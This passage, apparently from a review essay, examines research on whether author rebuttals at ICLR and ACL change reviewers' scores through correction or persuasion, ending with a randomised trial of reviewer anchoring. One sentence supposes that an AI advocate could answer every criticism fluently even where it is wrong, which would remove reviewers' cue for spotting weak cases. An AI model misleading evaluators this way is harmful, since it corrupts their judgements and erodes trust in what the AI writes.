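When the co-reviewers' average is one standard deviation higher, the odds go up by a factor of about 1.7:

exp(0.55 − 0.01) ≈ 1.72

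Both calculations hold the other features constant, so the co-reviewers' scores seem to matter even when comparing reviewers who started at the same score and had the same room to move. As at ACL, this isn't necessarily conformity. Kargaran and colleagues describe their results as correlations and note that they had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews.

The model leaves a lot unexplained, with a macro F1 of about 0.51 compared with 0.33 for random guessing. It recognised rises moderately well, with an F1 of 0.59, but recognised the rare falls poorly, with an F1 of 0.18. Some features of the authors' replies also helped predict score changes, mainly whether the replies offered evidence or a vague defence.

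### One in five of the top papers changes

Conferences accept a limited share of submissions, so a higher score helps a paper only if the paper overtakes others. Kargaran and colleagues therefore ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttal. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30%, about the share ICLR accepts, dropped out of that group after the rebuttal. The figure was more than 40% for the top 5% and about 10% for the top half.

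Small score changes can flip decisions because papers' average scores are so close together. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models acceptance at ICLR 2026 as a cutoff on the average score. Under this model, if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper changed their score by one level, the decision would flip for about 30% of submissions.

Kargaran and colleagues estimate from the turnover that rebuttals influence about one in five of the top papers. This estimate attributes every change of score to the rebuttal, including changes made within the first hour. It also doesn't measure whether the papers that moved up were better than the ones they replaced.

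Arbuzov and colleagues studied that question by simulating papers of known quality, meaning what independent reviewers would tend to agree on. They gave the papers initial scores about as noisy as ICLR's, then changed each score by the same amount as a randomly chosen real review that had the same initial score and was similarly far from its co-reviewers' scores. The simulated scores therefore moved as often and as far as real ones, but the changes reflected no new information about the papers.

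| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 32% replaced, real scores | 23% | 26% |
| Top 32% replaced, simulation | 19% | 21% |
| Simulated selections that belonged in the top 32%, before | 62.8% | 61.3% |
| Simulated selections that belonged in the top 32%, after | 59.6% | 57.7% |

The simulation reproduced about four-fifths of the real turnover while making the selection slightly worse. Only about a third of the papers that entered the list belonged there, compared with half of the papers they replaced. A turnover of 20% is therefore very weak evidence of correction, since scores that moved for no good reason could have produced most of it. The simulation doesn't show that real rebuttals do harm, because it leaves out by design anything that reviewers learn from them.

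In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33, but in the simulation it rose only to 0.26. Real reviewers of a paper therefore moved together more than their starting scores would suggest. They may all have responded to the same good evidence, or the same fluent author may have persuaded them all. They may also have responded to one another or to the area chair. The simulation includes none of these influences.

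### Why oral papers show the most agreement

Kargaran and colleagues measured disagreement as the average gap between pairs of scores for the same paper:

disagreement = average of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all pairs of reviewers i and j

Disagreement here is the average gap between reviewers' scores divided by 9, the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores. It fell by 10% in 2024, from 0.162 to 0.146, and by 9% in 2025. In rating points, the average gap in 2024 fell from about 1.46 to 1.31, so reviewers were still far from unanimous.

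The fall was much larger for the most successful papers. ICLR presents most accepted papers as posters, but promotes some to spotlights and a few to oral presentations.

| Final category | Fall in disagreement, 2024 | Fall in disagreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oral | 41% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 29% | 26% |
| Poster | 17% | 16% |
| Rejected | 7% | 6% |
| Withdrawn | 2% | 1% |

Kargaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that co-reviewers have more influence on potentially high-quality papers. But the categories come from decisions that area chairs made after the scores had changed, which alone would create much of the pattern.

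Suppose two papers both start with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 5. The reviewer who gave the first paper a 5 raises the score to 8, while the second paper's critic keeps the 5. The area chair makes the first paper an oral because it now has four clear accepts, and the second becomes a poster. Disagreement has fallen by 100% for the oral and not at all for the poster, and this would happen even if each critic had decided by tossing a coin. Sorting papers by their final category groups the cases where the critic raised the score under "oral" and leaves many of the cases where the critic didn't in the lower categories.

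The limited room at the top of the scale also contributes to falling disagreement. In 2025 only about 0.2% of initial scores were 10s, so 8 was effectively the highest score. If a paper's critics raise their scores while its supporters are already at 8, disagreement falls whatever the reason for the increases.

Grouping papers by their initial scores avoids the selection problem. Arbuzov and colleagues did something close to this for papers with one low review, at least two points below each of the others. In 2025 the low reviewer raised the score for 49% of these papers. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose low reviewer raised the score and 19% of the rest. The records don't show whether the reviewer or the area chair was persuaded first, so this difference may not be the effect of winning over one person. Reviewers who expect an area chair to accept a paper may raise their scores to match,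 as Dershowitz and Verma argued about ACL. A convincing rebuttal could also have moved the reviewer and the area chair separately.

The overall fall of 9 to 10% doesn't depend on the final categories, so this kind of selection can't explain it. Pooling, conformity, regression to the mean and correction are all still possible explanations.

### When a review reads better than its score

In *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) looked for signs in the text of initial reviews that scores would later change. They removed the score from each review and had a language model, Gemini Flash 3.0, predict it from the remaining text. They then compared the prediction with the reviewer's actual score.

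Reviewers later raised their scores in 31.9% of cases where the model predicted, from the review's text, a higher score than the reviewer had given. When the model predicted a lower score, only 8.3% rose. A review in the first group might praise a paper's idea, list two minor problems and give it a 3, while the model predicts a 5.

The difference has several plausible explanations. The reviewer may have picked the first score carelessly, in which case a later rise brings it into line with what they already thought. That is a correction in a sense, but the authors may have done little more than prompt the reviewer to look again. Or the reviewer may have deliberately started low to leave room to reward a good answer. A reviewer with mild objections may also be easier to persuade, whether or not the objections are sound.

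Part of the difference could come from how models predict scores. When a score is hard to predict, the safest guess is near the middle of the scale. If Gemini predicted a 5 for every review, every 3 would seem to have a text better than its score, and every 8 a text worse than its score. The comparison would then only separate low initial scores from high ones, and low scores rise more often anyway. Gemini's predictions surely reflect more of the review than that, but the figures of 8.3% and 31.9% probably reflect both the wording and the initial score. A fairer comparison would check whether, among reviews that gave a 3, scores rose more often when the text was kinder.

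This finding may also help explain Lu's result. If a review's wording indicates where its score will go, a model that reads only the text could give scores closer to the final score than to the initial one. A simpler possibility is that language models guess too high, which would make them look more accurate once scores had risen.

### How much is predictable before the authors reply

Louis and colleagues next compared how well different kinds of information predict which scores will move. They used 6,705 reviews with an active rebuttal exchange and measured success by AUC, short for "area under the curve". To understand AUC, pick one review at random whose score moved and another whose score stayed the same. AUC is the probability that the model gave the first review a higher predicted chance of moving, with ties counting as half:

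AUC = P(moved ranks above unmoved) + ½ · P(tie)

A model that guesses at random gets an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1. A model that always predicts no change also gets 0.5, even if most of its predictions are correct.

| What the model knows | AUC |
|---|---|
| A minimal set of facts about the initial reviews | 0.696 |
| The fuller structure of the initial reviews | 0.747 |
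| The initial reviews and the exchange with the authors | 0.804 |

The model ranks about 747 of 1,000 such pairs correctly using only what was known before the authors replied, and about 804 when it also uses the exchange. The initial reviews therefore account for roughly four-fifths of its improvement over guessing.

Rebuttals could cause more than a fifth of the changes. Suppose every low score came from a reviewer who had overlooked something in the appendix, and every such reviewer raised the score once the authors gave the page number. A model could predict every rise from the complaint in the initial review, so adding the exchange would not improve its AUC. Yet every rise would be a correction that depended on the rebuttal.

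The initial review could also predict every change if all the changes were persuasion. Reviewers who write mild reviews might give way to any confident reply, true or false, while those who write harsh ones never do. A high AUC is therefore compatible both with h far above f and with h equal to f.

The small gain from 0.747 to 0.804 suggests that differences between exchanges matter less than where the reviewer started. This applies only to papers whose authors took part. If most of them write competent rebuttals, submitting one could matter a great deal even if its details matter little. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite figures from Louis and colleagues that are consistent with this, with scores rising in 27.0% of reviews that authors replied to and 2.7% of those they didn't. As at ACL, authors who don't reply probably tend to have the worst scores, so the tenfold difference exaggerates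 the effect of replying.

The results also depend on the order in which information is added to the model. A review that raises a trivial problem tends to get a clear answer, so the review and the exchange contain some of the same information. Adding the exchange second credits all of this shared information to the initial review.

Arbuzov and colleagues also report how Louis and colleagues explain the effect of the starting score. Among the reviews with a reply that they studied closely, 62.8% of those below the paper's average rose, compared with 20.2% of those above it. They attribute this difference to how much room a score has to rise on a scale with a fixed top, and don't take it as evidence that reviewers had made up their minds before the rebuttal. This seems right as far as it goes, since a reviewer can be open to argument and still have no higher score to give.

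### Rebuttals that fail

To find what predicts a score change, Louis and colleagues had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, list 44 features of exchanges between reviewers and authors. Gemini Flash 3.0 then checked the features without knowing whether the score had changed. Twenty-three features reliably predicted the outcome across both models and in a held-out year of data. Louis and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each feature because testing many features makes chance findings more likely.

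Most of the reliable features describe ways in which rebuttals fail. Kargaran and colleagues similarly found that evasive or vague replies went with unchanged scores. It is apparently easier to recognise a reply that won't persuade the reviewer than one that will.

This might reflect well on reviewers. Authors often evade a criticism because they have no answer to it, and a reviewer who keeps a low score after an evasive reply may well be right. Such cases would lower f. But some authors have a good answer and present it badly, perhaps because they write poorly in English or ran out of time. A reviewer who then keeps the low score leaves a mistake in place, which lowers h, but the rebuttal would count as failed in either case.

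The features might also describe the reviewer's verdict as much as the authors' argument. For example, if a feature recorded that a concern remained unresolved at the end of the exchange, an unchanged score would be unsurprising.

The visible failures are probably the easiest for an AI advocate to fix. A capable model can answer every point directly and specifically, including those it is wrong about. If human judges rely on evasiveness as a sign of a weak case, they would lose that sign in the cases where the model is wrong.

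### The reset of 2026

In the 2026 cycle, ICLR had to do without reviewers' final scores, which made it an unusual test of how much a conference depends on them. The organisers learned of the flaw that had leaked names on 27 November 2025. In its account of the incident, ICLR reports that the leaked data covered more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference, and that outsiders offered reviewers bribes.

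The organisers had reports that people might have exploited the flaw as early as 11 November, the day ICLR released the reviews to authors, so the organisers couldn't trust any score that a reviewer had changed during the discussion. They stopped the discussion, which ICLR had planned to run from 12 November to 2 December, and restored every review's text and score to what they were when it began. They also gave each paper a new area chair so nobody would know whom to pressure. Starting again with new reviewers would have been cleaner, but the organisers judged the extra work unreasonable.

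The new area chairs read the original reviews and the authors' and reviewers' discussion comments, which had been kept. They could also consult two colleagues on difficult cases. ICLR asked the area chairs to infer how each paper would have fared if the discussion had continued as normal. If a reviewer had written that a reply settled their main concern, an area chair could take that into account even though the score no longer reflected it.

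The organisers later reported that acceptance had followed reviewers' opinions much as in previous years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is some evidence that the area chairs didn't decide erratically. But they could also have produced a similar pattern by ignoring the rebuttals and following the initial scores, so the report doesn't establish that the same papers were accepted as would have been otherwise.

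A more demanding check, possible with public data, is to compare how closely decisions followed initial scores in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, the initial average score separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.870, and the final average with an AUC of 0.944. About a quarter of the accepted papers had not been among the top papers by initial score. If the 2026 decisions followed the initial scores much more closely than this, the area chairs probably gave the rebuttals less weight than reviewers normally do. If they departed from the initial scores about as often as in 2025, then one area chair working from the written exchange changed which papers were accepted roughly as much as several reviewers changing their scores. Neither result would show that the decisions were right.

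The reset also means that public scores from different years aren't directly comparable. The public scores are final for 2024 and 2025 but initial for 2026. The initial scores for the two earlier years survive only in private archives and the datasets made from them. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), a study of how authors' reputations affect ratings, uses 2026 scores collected from OpenReview and describes them as the scores after the authors' response and the discussion, but they almost certainly date from before both. If someone compared the public scores of 2025 and 2026, reviewers would appear to have suddenly become harsher and less inclined to agree, when the main difference might be that ICLR had removed the effects of the rebuttal.

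## Which reviewers reply and which criticisms authors answer

In about half of ICLR's 2025 reviews, the reviewer never replied to the authors, but reviewers who raised their scores nearly always did. Authors also answer some criticisms and leave others unanswered. Engagement by either side is associated with higher scores, but this could be true even if engaging had no effect on anyone's judgement.

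### Reviewers who write back

Kargaran and colleagues counted how often reviewers took part in the discussion with authors:

| What happened to the score | Reviewer took part, 2024 | Reviewer took part, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 81% | 87% |
| Fell | 51% | 66% |
| Stayed the same | 31% | 39% |
| All reviews | 40% | 51% |

About 40% of the reviewers who took part in the discussion in 2025 raised their scores, compared with 6% of those who stayed silent. This difference alone doesn't show that getting a reviewer to reply makes them more than six times as likely to raise their score.

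However, a reviewer who has decided to raise a score usually writes to say so. Suppose 100 reviewers read the rebuttal and decide before writing anything, 23 to raise the score and 77 not to. If 87% of the 23 then post a message, and 39% of the 77 do, 50 reviewers write and 50 don't. Twenty of the 50 who write raise their scores (40%), and so do three of the 50 who don't (6%). These are the 2025 figures, even though the discussion in this example changed nobody's mind.

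Reviewers who lowered their scores also wrote more often than those who changed nothing. In the regression that Kargaran and colleagues fitted to 4,000 papers, the number of messages a reviewer posted has a weight of 0.20 for raising the score, 0.17 for lowering it and −0.37 for keeping it. A reviewer who posts one standard deviation more messages therefore has about 1.8 times the odds of raising the score rather than keeping it, and about 1.7 times the odds of lowering it. If talking to authors mainly made reviewers more favourable, the odds of raising the score should increase much more than the odds of lowering it. The similar increases could mean that reviewers write to explain changes they have already made, or that discussion makes them reconsider in either direction.

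In 2025, authors also replied less often to reviews whose scores stayed the same (66%) than to those whose scores rose (96%). About a third of the reviewers who kept their scores therefore had no reply to answer.

Silence is also hard to interpret. Reviewers who posted nothing made 13% of the rises in 2025 and 19% in 2024, so some silent reviewers had clearly read something that changed their minds. Others probably never opened the rebuttal. For a reviewer who doesn't read it, h and f are both zero, because no argument, good or bad, can succeed. Suppose that reviewers who read rebuttals accept 80% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, but that half of all reviewers don't read them. Across all reviewers, h is then 0.4 and f is 0.1, so invalid rebuttals rarely succeed, but 60% of mistaken criticisms survive even when authors validly rebut them.

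If a conference pushes silent reviewers to respond, both numbers will probably rise. Whether that is an improvement depends on how carefully those reviewers read.

### What successful rebuttals have in common

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*, studied the authors' side of the exchange at ICLR 2022. They downloaded the reviews on 10 November 2021, the day after ICLR released them, and again in March 2022. They collected 13,021 reviews of 3,338 papers, and 12,863 of those reviews had both an initial and a final score. They would have missed any change a reviewer made in the first few hours after the release.

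The researchers counted a rebuttal as successful if the reviewer's score went up, which happened in 18% of reviews. Authors did not reply to 3,089 reviews, and the score rose anyway in 2.8% of them. Among reviews that got a reply, the success rate works out to about 23%.

For each common piece of advice to authors, Huang and colleagues then compared replies that followed it with replies that didn't. When a feature varied by degree, they compared the top third of replies with the bottom third.

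| Advice | Measure | Score rose, advice followed | Score rose, not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hard | Total words in replies | 36% | 9% |
| Work hard | More than two replies | 34% | 12% |
| Be polite | Number of polite and positive phrases | 34% | 14% |
| Build consensus | Mentions another reviewer | 29% | 21% |
| Add references | Cites other work | 28% | 19% |
| Miss nothing | Shares vocabulary with the review | 26% | 17% |
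| Miss nothing | Resembles the review in meaning | 23% | 21% |

The impressive-looking figures in the top three rows are based on messages from the whole exchange, including those written after the reviewer had decided. When a reviewer announces a higher score and the authors thank them warmly, the higher score has led to another reply, more words and more polite phrases. As at ACL, longer replies also have more room for polite phrases.

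Authors can also cite a favourable co-reviewer, for example by noting that another reviewer found the experiments convincing. Huang and colleagues suggest that this works through peer influence. But authors can only do this if they have a favourable co-reviewer, and papers with favourable co-reviewers see more score increases anyway.

The advice most relevant to selective engagement is to miss nothing, but it has the weakest measure, which is how closely a reply resembles the review. A reply can resemble a review because it answers every criticism or because it repeats the reviewer's words before changing the subject. The two versions of the measure also give different results, with a gap of nine points on shared vocabulary and only two on meaning. Huang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 throughout, but a two-point gap between groups of about 3,200 reviews would normally give a p-value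 of around 0.03.

None of these comparisons holds the initial scores constant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the limits of comparing averages and recommend causal analysis. Their own prediction model suggests that little difference might remain after controlling for the scores. Using the scores and the pattern of agreement among reviewers, the model reached an AUC of 0.770. Adding the authors' strategies, the text of the exchange and facts about the paper raised this to only 0.774. The strategies alone reached 0.714, so they do help to predict score increases, but they mostly duplicate information already in the scores, presumably because authors with promising papers try harder.

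### Evidence, vagueness and evasion

Kargaran and colleagues looked more closely at the content of replies. They used GPT-4o to record, for each criticism in their sample of papers, whether the authors answered it, whether they agreed with it, and whether they offered evidence or only a vague defence. Its labels matched human ones 81% of the time. They then added the labels to the regression. The table shows some of the resulting weights, with the standard deviation over ten runs in brackets.

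| Feature | Weight for raising the score | Weight for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's initial score | −1.01 (0.03) | 0.08 (0.02) |
| Evidence-backed clarification | 0.23 (0.10) | −0.20 (0.09) |
| Vague or generic defence | −0.29 (0.15) | 0.26 (0.12) |
| Evasion (playing down the criticism) | −0.10 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.07) |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | 0.19 (0.09) | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Technical details of the method | −0.15 (0.06) | 0.14 (0.05) |

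The first few results are encouraging, but the weights for reply strategies are small and unstable compared with the weight of the initial score. For vague defence, the range within two standard deviations of the estimate runs from −0.59 to just above zero. The real uncertainty is wider, because all ten runs used the same sample of papers and the same imperfect labels.

The bottom two rows are surprising, because saying "we agree" with no justification seems to help and explaining the method in detail seems to hurt. Kargaran and colleagues conclude from the first result that bare agreement can help raise scores. A more mundane explanation is that the categories overlap. Their scheme counts bare agreement as a type of vague defence, so a reply that contains it gets both the positive weight for bare agreement and the negative weight for vagueness, which partly cancel. The scheme likewise counts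 technical detail as a type of evidence.

Evidence-backed clarification also mixes correction with repair, because it includes both pointing to a result already in the paper and running a new experiment during the rebuttal. The scheme has separate labels for the two, so someone could use this dataset to test which changes scores more.

### Two attempts at causal evidence

A large randomised trial at ICLR 2025 bears only indirectly on the exchange between authors and reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five language models that read a review and privately sent the reviewer suggestions. It suggested adding detail to vague comments, pointed to passages that might already answer a question, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, which arrived about an hour after they submitted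 the review and before the authors saw it.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which they selected none, half or all of the reviews for feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews and left out 22,364. Among reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group.

| Later exchange | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
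| Average length of reviewer's replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who edited a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Because of the randomisation, we can be fairly confident that the feedback caused the longer rebuttals and replies. The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant. The figures for edited scores count changes in either direction to any score on the form, including confidence and presentation, so they don't measure how often the overall rating rose.

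Feedback lengthened the discussion, and scores then moved slightly more, but this doesn't show that discussion moves scores, because the feedback also changed the reviews. A reviewer who replaces a vague complaint with a specific request gives the authors something they can do. If they do it, the reviewer has a good reason to raise the score, however long the discussion was. To isolate the effect of engagement, a conference could send reminders to a random half of its silent reviewers without giving them feedback on their reviews.

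One example from the trial illustrates why a successful correction may not raise a score. A reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead, which removed the mistake but still left a criticism to answer.

Cases like this were rare, because Thakkar and colleagues allowed the system to challenge a misunderstanding only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. If a conference recorded more of these challenges without showing them to reviewers, it would have a set of criticisms that the system, rather than the reviewer, had identified as mistaken. It could then estimate h by measuring how often authors got those criticisms withdrawn.

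Li, Aldarmaki and colleagues (2025), in *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?*, try to infer what causes reviewers to change their ratings, using ICLR records rather than an experiment. They assume that a few hidden qualities of the reviewers and authors drive the changes, and they use subscores for traits such as openness, clarity and directness as partial labels for those qualities. They prove that, under what they call "mild assumptions", data from several different distributions can identify the hidden qualities, meaning that no substantially different set would fit the data equally well.

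These assumptions are "mild" in the mathematical sense, but peer review could easily violate them. The subscores have to track the qualities they are supposed to represent. More importantly, any causal estimate from records like these has to measure or model everything that affects both the reply and the score, including whether the authors are right. Authors with a true answer can give it clearly and directly, while authors without one tend to hedge. If a model includes clarity but not truth, its estimate of clarity's effect will include some of the effect of being right, and anyone relying on it would advise authors who are wrong to write more clearly.

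### What authors concede, contest and ignore

Several research groups have matched individual criticisms to the authors' answers. The most carefully annotated collection, *DISAPERE* (Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues, 2021), is fairly small, with 506 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from ICLR 2019 and 2020. Computer science graduate students labeled every sentence, which took more than 850 hours.

About 48% of rebuttal sentences go along with the reviewer, mostly by answering a question, and 16% dispute something. The rest are mostly thanks, headings and summaries. Authors who respond to an outright criticism seldom concede it. Of all rebuttal sentences, 10.4% reject a criticism, 2.4% play down its importance and 2.7% concede it. Counting sentences exaggerates the imbalance, since a defence may take ten sentences when a concession takes only one. The annotators agreed only moderately on these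 labels, partly because answering a criticism is hard to distinguish from rejecting it.

Kennard and colleagues noticed that authors often treat a criticism as a request. For example, a reviewer writes that the evaluation is too narrow to support the paper's claim, and the authors reply that they have added a dataset. This may fix the problem, but it may also replace a judgement the authors would struggle to overturn with a task they can complete.

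They also propose a measure called agreeability, the share of a rebuttal's argumentative sentences that go along with the reviewer:

agreeability = concurring sentences / (concurring sentences + disputing sentences)

They suggest that low agreeability could alert area chairs to a bad review even when the reviewers' scores don't differ much. But authors control this number, so if area chairs gave extra scrutiny to heavily disputed reviews, authors would have a reason to dispute sound ones.

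*RbtAct* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger collection, with 75,542 review points from 4,825 ICLR 2024 papers. Wu, Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to split the reviews into separate points, match each point to its answer, and classify what the paper's authors did about it.

| Subject of the criticism | Authors report a revision | Promise one | Defend or deflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 61% | 22% | 17% |
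| Writing | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Experiments | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| Reproducibility | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Evaluation | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| Theory | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| Novelty | 33% | 12% | 55% |
| All | 44% | 13% | 43% |

Most disputes over correction and persuasion should fall in the right-hand column, where authors say that the paper already covers the point or that the claim stands. In more than half of the answers, authors make or promise a change, so many of the higher scores that follow may reflect repairs to the paper. Some revisions follow a misreading, as when authors reword a passage that confused the reviewer. The labels also rely on what authors wrote in the rebuttal, so they don't show whether promised revisions were made. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for research, lists ensuring that authors follow through on revisions among the main challenges in this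 area.

Authors defend themselves most on theory and novelty, and concede most on writing and presentation. That could be reasonable, because a confusing figure is easier to fix than a weak idea. It also means that when reviewers have to decide whether to believe the authors, it tends to be on the points that matter most.

We still don't know how often authors ignore a criticism. Wu and colleagues removed every point for which they found no plausible answer, along with answers that merely restated the question, so their figure of 1.8% for deflection is probably too low. Kennard and colleagues linked rebuttal sentences to the review in DISAPERE, but don't report how much of the review has no link. Kargaran and colleagues coded each point as answered or not answered, but didn't publish the totals. We know only how often authors ignore an entire review, which was 24% of the time at ICLR 2022,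 20% in 2024 and 27% in 2025.

For *ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the newest collection, annotators examined 2,000 criticisms from ICLR, NeurIPS and EMNLP that software had matched to answers, and kept 1,000. Each answer they kept had to address the criticism directly and substantively, contain a concrete revision, and survive any later discussion. At most half of the answers were therefore indirect or empty. The true share is probably much smaller, because requiring a concrete revision would exclude most of the 43% of answers that defend or deflect.

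### Three good answers and one omission

Suppose a paper reports that a new method detects tumours in scans better than existing ones. A reviewer gives the paper a 2 and lists four problems: one figure is hard to read, the authors missed a related paper, they don't state a training setting, and some patients seem to appear in both the training and test data. The authors redraw the figure, add the citation, supply the setting and thank the reviewer for a careful reading, but they don't mention the patients.

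A reviewer who counts answers sees three of four problems resolved and raises the score to 4. But if the same patients are in both the training and test sets, the method may have memorised them, and the paper has no reliable result, however good the other three answers are.

The omission is itself evidence. The authors can check their own patient list in an afternoon, so if the reviewer were wrong they would almost certainly say so. Suppose the reviewer was initially 60% sure that the overlap was real. Suppose also that authors skip such a point 60% of the time when the criticism is right and only 5% of the time when it is wrong. After the rebuttal, the reviewer should believe that the overlap is real with probability

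(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

The reviewer should be more worried than before but has raised the score by two points. If three answers are enough for this reviewer, authors get the higher score whether they refute the fourth criticism or leave it unanswered because it is sound. So h and f are both 1 for the criticism that decides the paper's worth.

When authors may skip points, as at ICML, their silence is less informative, because those hiding a weakness have the same excuse as those who ran out of space. If authors with a good answer would leave it out 30% of the time for lack of space, the same calculation gives only 0.75.

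The count also depends on how someone divides the review into criticisms. *Paper2Rebuttal* (2026), an AI system that helps authors respond to reviewers, merges criticisms that share the same core objection. If the three small problems became a single complaint about presentation, the authors would have answered one point out of two. A busy reviewer will also find the small answers easiest to verify. A glance can confirm that a figure is now readable, while checking for overlapping patients requires data that only the authors have.

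Rules that require an answer to every point would stop authors from ignoring a criticism. But the authors could still reply only that they had split the data according to standard practice, and a reviewer who counts answers would mark all four criticisms as answered.

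## A randomised trial of anchoring

Authors often complain that reviewers stick to their first scores. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, by Ryan Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, reports what is to their knowledge the first randomised trial of such anchoring in peer review. Some reviewers saw a misleadingly weak result first and the real one later, and their final scores were close to those of reviewers who saw the real result from the start. The trial found no evidence of anchoring, but it was too small to rule out a fair amount of it.

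### Why conference records can't show anchoring

Anchored reviewers adjust their scores too little, so to detect anchoring we need to know how much adjustment would have been enough. Conference records show a reviewer's scores before and after the rebuttal, but not the score the reviewer would have given if the paper had included the rebuttal's information from the start. When only 13% of scores change, as at ACL 2018, reviewers may be stubborn, or most rebuttals may give them little reason to change their scores.

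Simulations can leave the same ambiguity. *AgentReview* (2024) simulated peer review with language models and found that removing the rebuttal stage barely changed which papers were accepted. It offers anchoring as one explanation. Another is that every paper improves during the rebuttal, so the ranking stays about the same.

The idea of anchoring comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one of their experiments, people had a few seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the numbers were in ascending order and 2,250 when they were in descending order. The right answer is 40,320. People presumably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward, but not by enough. A reviewer's initial score is a similar kind of anchor, because the reviewer produced it, just as people in the experiment produced their own starting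 numbers.

*Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that an anchor affects how people weigh later information but doesn't fundamentally change how they search for evidence. A reviewer who looks for new faults to justify the old score is therefore showing confirmation bias rather than anchoring, though the score may end up just as low.

### The frozen figure

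The 108 participants were PhD students or PhD holders who had published in computer science within the previous five years. Each spent half an hour on a video call with an experimenter, reviewing the same paper, which the researchers had written themselves. It described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites, and its main result was a chart of customer ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

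The 54 people in the control group saw the chart as an animation in which ratings rose from 2.21 to 2.63. The other 54 saw the animation stuck on its first frame, where ratings had reached only 2.23.

The review form had a field for comments on any animated figures, or "N/A" if there were none. When someone in the experimental group answered "N/A", the experimenter acted confused, secretly put the working animation on the page and suggested reloading it. The participant then saw the full result and could edit any part of the review. The researchers could therefore compare the experimental group's initial scores, its revised scores and the control group's scores.

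Without anchoring, the revised scores should look like the control scores, as long as the two groups don't differ in any other way. Most of the design's odd features are meant to remove such differences.

A real rebuttal may be weak or debatable, so a reviewer who keeps a low score may disagree with it. The researchers therefore made the correction numerical and large, and wrote the paper so that the corrected result mattered most. The correction was also relevant to every participant, whatever they had criticised.

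Reviewers may also penalise authors for a mistake even after the authors fix it. This could look like anchoring but be reasonable. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in the Conference Rebuttal Process*, his master's thesis on the same experiment, Liu (2023) imagines a paper with two proofs, only one of which the reviewer fully understands. If that proof contains an error, the reviewer has reason to trust the other one less, and correcting the error doesn't fully restore that trust. In the trial, participants believed a technical fault had frozen the figure, so they had no reason to blame the authors.

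The two groups also had to end up with the same paper. Authors normally rebut a particular review, but the control group couldn't write initial reviews without anchoring themselves. The frozen figure needed the same correction whatever the review contained, so the researchers could prepare the correction in advance. They kept the chart's numbers out of the text so that the wording fitted both versions.

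Finally, people may behave differently if they know that a study is about changing one's mind, so the researchers told participants that the study was about how new types of media affect reviews. This also explained the question about animations. The researchers planned to exclude anyone who worked out that the study was about re-reviewing or rebuttals, but nobody did.

### How much of the gap closed

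Participants gave an overall score from 1 to 10 and scores from 1 to 4 in five categories. The figure should most affect the score for "evaluation", which covers how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions.

| Mean score | Experimental group, initial | Experimental group, revised | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

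The share of the gap that closed is the experimental group's rise divided by its initial distance from the control group:

overall: (5.91 − 5.52) / (6.04 − 5.52) = 0.75

evaluation: (2.39 − 1.91) / (2.35 − 1.91) ≈ 1.09

Reviewers closed about 75% of the gap in overall scores and slightly more than all of the gap in evaluation scores. The remaining quarter of the overall gap is consistent with anchoring, but chance differences between the two groups could easily have produced it.

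For their main test, Liu and colleagues used the Vargha-Delaney A, an effect size that works like the AUC in the ICLR analyses. It is the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen revised score, with ties counting as half. If neither group tends to score higher, A is 0.5. Anchoring would raise A above 0.5 by keeping the revised scores too low.

| Control scores compared with | A, overall (95% interval) | A, evaluation (95% interval) |
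|---|---|---|
| Initial scores | 0.59 (0.48–0.69) | 0.64 (0.54–0.73) |
| Revised scores | 0.50 (0.40–0.61) | 0.49 (0.38–0.59) |

Both values for the revised scores are almost exactly what we would expect without anchoring, and neither test was significant (p = 0.61 for both).

The researchers had preregistered a different analysis, meaning they had publicly committed to it in advance. It compared only the mean overall scores. They later argued that means are less meaningful because the steps on a review form aren't necessarily equal, and they added the evaluation scores because the figure affected those most directly. Liu's thesis reports the original test, which found a difference of 0.13 points (p = 0.35), so the change of method didn't affect the conclusion.

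### What the trial could have missed

The interval for overall scores runs from about 0.40 to 0.61, which includes 0.59, the value for the initial scores. The control group could therefore still have tended to score higher after the correction, by as much as it seemed to before.

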